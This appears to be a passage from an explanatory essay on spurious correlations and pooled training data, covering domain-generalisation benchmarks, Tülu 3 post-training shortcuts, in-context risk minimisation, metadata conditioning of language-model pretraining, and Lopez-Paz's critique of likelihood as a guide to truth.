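The rows with sketches show how adding data can create a shortcut. If every sketch in training shows one of a few objects, the sketch style becomes evidence for those objects. Kempf and colleagues suspected that their models had learned this shortcut. When they replaced these sketches with sketches of objects that were not possible answers in the test, accuracy rose by 8 to 9 points. The replacements came from a different dataset, which may account for part of the gain.

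Pretraining also makes benchmarks such as DomainBed harder to interpret. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) studied CLIP models fine-tuned on some of a benchmark's environments and tested on another. Before fine-tuning, they measured how closely the model's numerical representation of each test picture matched that of its correct label. After fine-tuning, accuracy was close to zero on the worst-matched pictures and close to perfect on the best-matched. Similarity to the nearest picture in a pretraining collection of 400 million predicted accuracy much less well, so having similar pictures in the pretraining data is not enough for high accuracy.

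The match score is close to a measure of whether the model already recognised the picture, so it is unsurprising that it bears some relation to later accuracy. But the result suggests that fine-tuning on several environments added little where pretraining had failed. Recent methods did no better than older ones on the poorly matched pictures.

These two studies mainly concern unfamiliar styles, whereas *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) directly tests spurious correlations in models that answer questions about pictures. It collects 124 kinds of misleading pattern from real data and finds that 15 large models often rely on them. Fine-tuning on artificial examples of some patterns also helped with others, but somewhat reduced overall performance. The findings show that broad pretraining has not removed the models' reliance on misleading patterns, although a collection of such patterns cannot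 be used to estimate how often they cause errors in ordinary use.

### Shortcuts from merged datasets

The clearest recent evidence on pooling data comes from post-training, the stage that turns a pretrained language model into an assistant. Developers combine many datasets at this stage, each intended to teach a particular behaviour. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) traced several faults in Tülu 3, whose training data are public, to accidental differences between its datasets.

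For example, Tülu 3 sometimes wrote unrequested code in answer to formally worded questions. The word "elucidate" occurs about 2,000 times in its training data, 85% of them in a single coding dataset. If nearly every answer in that dataset contains code, formal wording helps predict code only once the developers merge the dataset with others, as with the metal token on the X-rays.

Another dataset has about 11,000 prompts that train the model to challenge a user's premises. About 250 of them are questions about when someone invented something they did not invent, such as when James Watt invented the aeroplane. The trained model also wrongly rejected the premise that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. When Murray and colleagues retrained the model with fewer of these false-premise questions, or with added examples whose premises were true, it rejected fewer true premises.

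This result supports both sides. Ordinary training on pooled data, with no invariance penalty, worked better once the pool contained the right variety. But the 940,000 training examples had not happened to include that variety, and somebody had to find out what was missing. A record of which dataset each example came from makes this easier.

Murray and colleagues measured accidental associations in versions of Tülu 3 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, which shared data for the first stage of post-training. All three learned the associations, and the smallest was the most consistently affected. Because the data stayed the same, this comparison tests the effect of model size, not of broader data.

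Murray and colleagues also searched for such faults in six commercial models. For each model and type of fault, an automated search produced 75 prompts. The share of prompts that led the model to wrongly contradict the user ranged from 9% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 52% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Because the search looked for prompts that cause failures, these figures are not error rates for ordinary conversations. Adding the published system prompts, the standing instructions that Anthropic gives its Claude models, greatly reduced the failures. The models' training data are not public, so Murray and colleagues could not trace the faults to their source.

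### Context as environment

A model can also use the differences between environments without receiving a label for each. Gupta, Jegelka and colleagues (2023), in *Context is Environment*, proposed in-context risk minimisation (ICRM), which lets the model infer the environment from other examples. Training repeats three steps:

1. Choose a training environment at random and draw a sequence of examples from it.
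2. Feed the inputs in order to a transformer, the type of network used in language models. It predicts each label from the current input and all the earlier inputs, but not their labels.
3. Adjust the network to reduce the total loss over the sequence.

At test time, unlabelled inputs from a new environment arrive one by one, and the earlier ones serve as context for the later ones.

Gupta and colleagues prove that without context, the ideal ICRM predictor equals the pooled ERM predictor. As the context from a training environment grows, the ICRM predictor's loss approaches that of the best predictor for that environment, provided the context reveals everything relevant about the environment. This improves on ERM whenever knowing the environment would help predict the label.

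In World A, shape and background indicate the same animal in 71% of pictures from the first environment and 78% from the second. A learner can measure this agreement without labels, so with a long enough context it can tell which environment it is in. It can then follow the shape in the first, with 85% accuracy, and the background in the second, with 90%. If contexts were drawn from the pool instead, agreement would always be about 74.5% and accuracy would stay at 85%. A context of 100 pictures is too short to identify the environment reliably, because the standard error of the agreement rate is more than 4 points.

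In the third environment, the two features agree in only 22% of pictures. No training context looked like this, so the training data do not determine what the model will do. If it treats the new environment like the first, which resembles it more than the second does, it will follow the shape and be 85% accurate. In Colored MNIST, though, colour is more reliable than the digit in both training environments. A learner that copies the rule from either one will follow colour in the test environment and be only 10% accurate.

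A further theorem covers some new environments, assuming that features are Gaussian, with averages and spread that depend on the label and the environment. Unlabelled data can reveal two clusters but not which label belongs to each, so the learner chooses the assignment that looks more like a training environment. The guarantee excludes new environments that look more like a training environment with its labels swapped. Gupta and colleagues warn that such learners may "zoom in" on harmful spurious correlations.

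"Context is Environment" tested ICRM on handwriting from new writers, digits rotated by new angles, tissue slides from a new hospital and photographs with new kinds of corruption. It also trained a version on contexts that mixed examples from all the training environments. Both versions were tested with contexts from the new environment.

| Average test accuracy (%) | ERM | ICRM, no context | ICRM, 100 inputs as context | Mixed version, no context | Mixed version, 100 inputs as context |
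|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwriting | 79.3 | 78.7 | 87.8 | 77.6 | 80.9 |
| Rotated digits | 94.2 | 93.6 | 96.2 | 88.9 | 92.7 |
| Tissue slides | 68.6 | 92.0 | 90.8 | 92.9 | 90.7 |
| Corrupted photographs | 31.8 | 38.3 | 39.2 | 38.4 | 39.3 |

The handwriting result is the kind of evidence that the original argument about MNIST lacked. With the same network and data, mixing writers within the training sequences lowered accuracy on new writers by about 7 points. However, the model benefited by adapting to each writer, as in Wagstaff's example of the ambiguous digit, rather than by identifying what all writers share.

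Separating the environments made no difference on the tissue slides and the corrupted photographs. On the slides, ICRM beat ERM by 23 points even without context at test time, which the theory does not predict, and adding context slightly lowered its accuracy. Gupta and colleagues suggest that training with context produces better features. The transformer alone does not explain the gain, since the same network trained without context was only 50.1% accurate.

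ICRM also suggests a different way to find an invariant relation. IRM looks for one by removing features, but adding information about the environment can reveal one too. Gupta and colleagues give the example

y = α·x₁ + β·(average of x₂ in the environment) + noise

This relation is the same everywhere, but a single pair of inputs does not contain the average. If x₁ and x₂ are correlated, a regression on them alone gives the wrong coefficient for x₁, and adding the averages to the regression corrects it.

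### Labelling documents with their source

Language models already receive some information about which environment a text comes from. Developers shuffle the documents in a training corpus but not the words within each document, so the opening of a text often indicates what kind of source it came from. Several studies have tested whether an explicit source label adds anything.

In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put the website's name (such as en.wikipedia.org) in front of each document. They included the name in the model's input but did not train the model to predict it. For the last 10% of training they left the names out, so that the model would also work without them. A model with 1.6 billion parameters, trained this way on 160 billion tokens (words or parts of words), averaged 56.7% on ten standard tests, compared with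 55.7% for ordinary training. Ordinary training needed 240 billion tokens to reach the same score. When they kept the names in until the end, the average on tests without names fell to 50.3%.

Replacing each website's name with a random string worked just as well. The benefit therefore came from knowing which documents belong together, information that pooling discards. Each experiment was a single training run, though Gao and colleagues expect little variation between runs.

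The tests measured general ability, not resistance to spurious correlations. Source labels also serve a different purpose here than in IRM, because they let the model learn what is peculiar to each source. A user can exploit this by putting the name of a source in front of a question. Accuracy on a test of common-sense knowledge rose from 54.7% to 60.9% with the name of a trivia site, and fell to 53.6% with the name of 4chan, a message board known for offensive content.

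*URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) also found that adding web addresses speeds up training. A model trained with them on 60 billion tokens did as well as one trained without them on 100 billion. Quality scores and labels for topic and format made no noticeable difference. Gao and colleagues had found topics as useful as website names, but their topic labels were more specific, such as "technology leader biography".

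Source labels can also do harm. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) used artificial languages in which the hidden source of each text was known. Models trained with source labels were worse than models trained without them at inferring the source from short prompts. A likely explanation is that a model that usually receives the label gets less practice at inferring the source from the text. With longer prompts, the models trained with labels inferred the source about as well as the others and did better on downstream tasks.

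### Likelihood and truth

In *Against All Likelihood*, Lopez-Paz extends the case against pooling data to the truth of language models' output. Maximum-likelihood training raises the probability these models assign to the text in their corpus. He argues that likelihood is neither necessary nor sufficient for truth. Unlikely things happen every day, such as lottery wins, and a falsehood becomes likely if the corpus repeats it often enough.

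Suppose a corpus states a million times that Berlin is the capital of France. A model that repeats this is doing what it was trained to do. A person would check whether encyclopedias, newspapers and teachers agree, and would reject a claim found in one large source but contradicted by all the others. A pooled corpus without source labels shows how often a claim occurs, but not how many independent sources support it.

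Penguin Random House describes IRM algorithms as the practical form of the principle in Lopez-Paz's book. In the paper he concedes that the evidence for IRM over ERM was limited. He says this is because a label carries very little information about how a model reached it, and because the two-level problem is hard to solve. He expects language models to offer more to compare, because they can write out their reasoning. A model might explain that it chose "water bird" because of the water in the picture, although such explanations are not always faithful.

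He sketches a procedure for use when a model answers a question:

1. Ask the model which perspectives or circumstances could change the answer.
2. Put the question to it again from each of them.
3. Ask it what the answers have in common, and keep only that.

For a list of symptoms, the perspectives might be those of a rheumatologist, a haematologist and an endocrinologist. If their answers have nothing in common, the model should decline to answer. With too many perspectives, the answers may have only a trivial statement in common. Lopez-Paz reports no experiments with the procedure.

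Tests by Murray and colleagues suggest one kind of error the procedure could catch. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered "No" to "Is 2+5=7?" in all 20 trials, but never to "Is it true that 2+5=7?". In a similar case, it called 5+8=13 incorrect and then gave 5+8=13 as the correct answer. If its other replies follow this pattern, the verdict changes with the wording while the sum it gives stays the same, so the procedure would keep the sum. A majority vote might have kept the wrong verdict, since the model answered mostly "No" to about two thirds of the 60 wordings.

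The procedure cannot catch an error that is the same in every context. If Berlin appears as the capital of France throughout the corpus, the model will probably give that answer from every perspective, and the agreement will make the answer look more reliable than it is. IRM has the same problem when cows stand on grass equally often in every training environment. Lopez-Paz acknowledges that the contexts of a single model are not independent sources, and recommends also using other models, retrieved documents or experiments. Other models are only a partial remedy, because those trained on much the same web pages can share errors.
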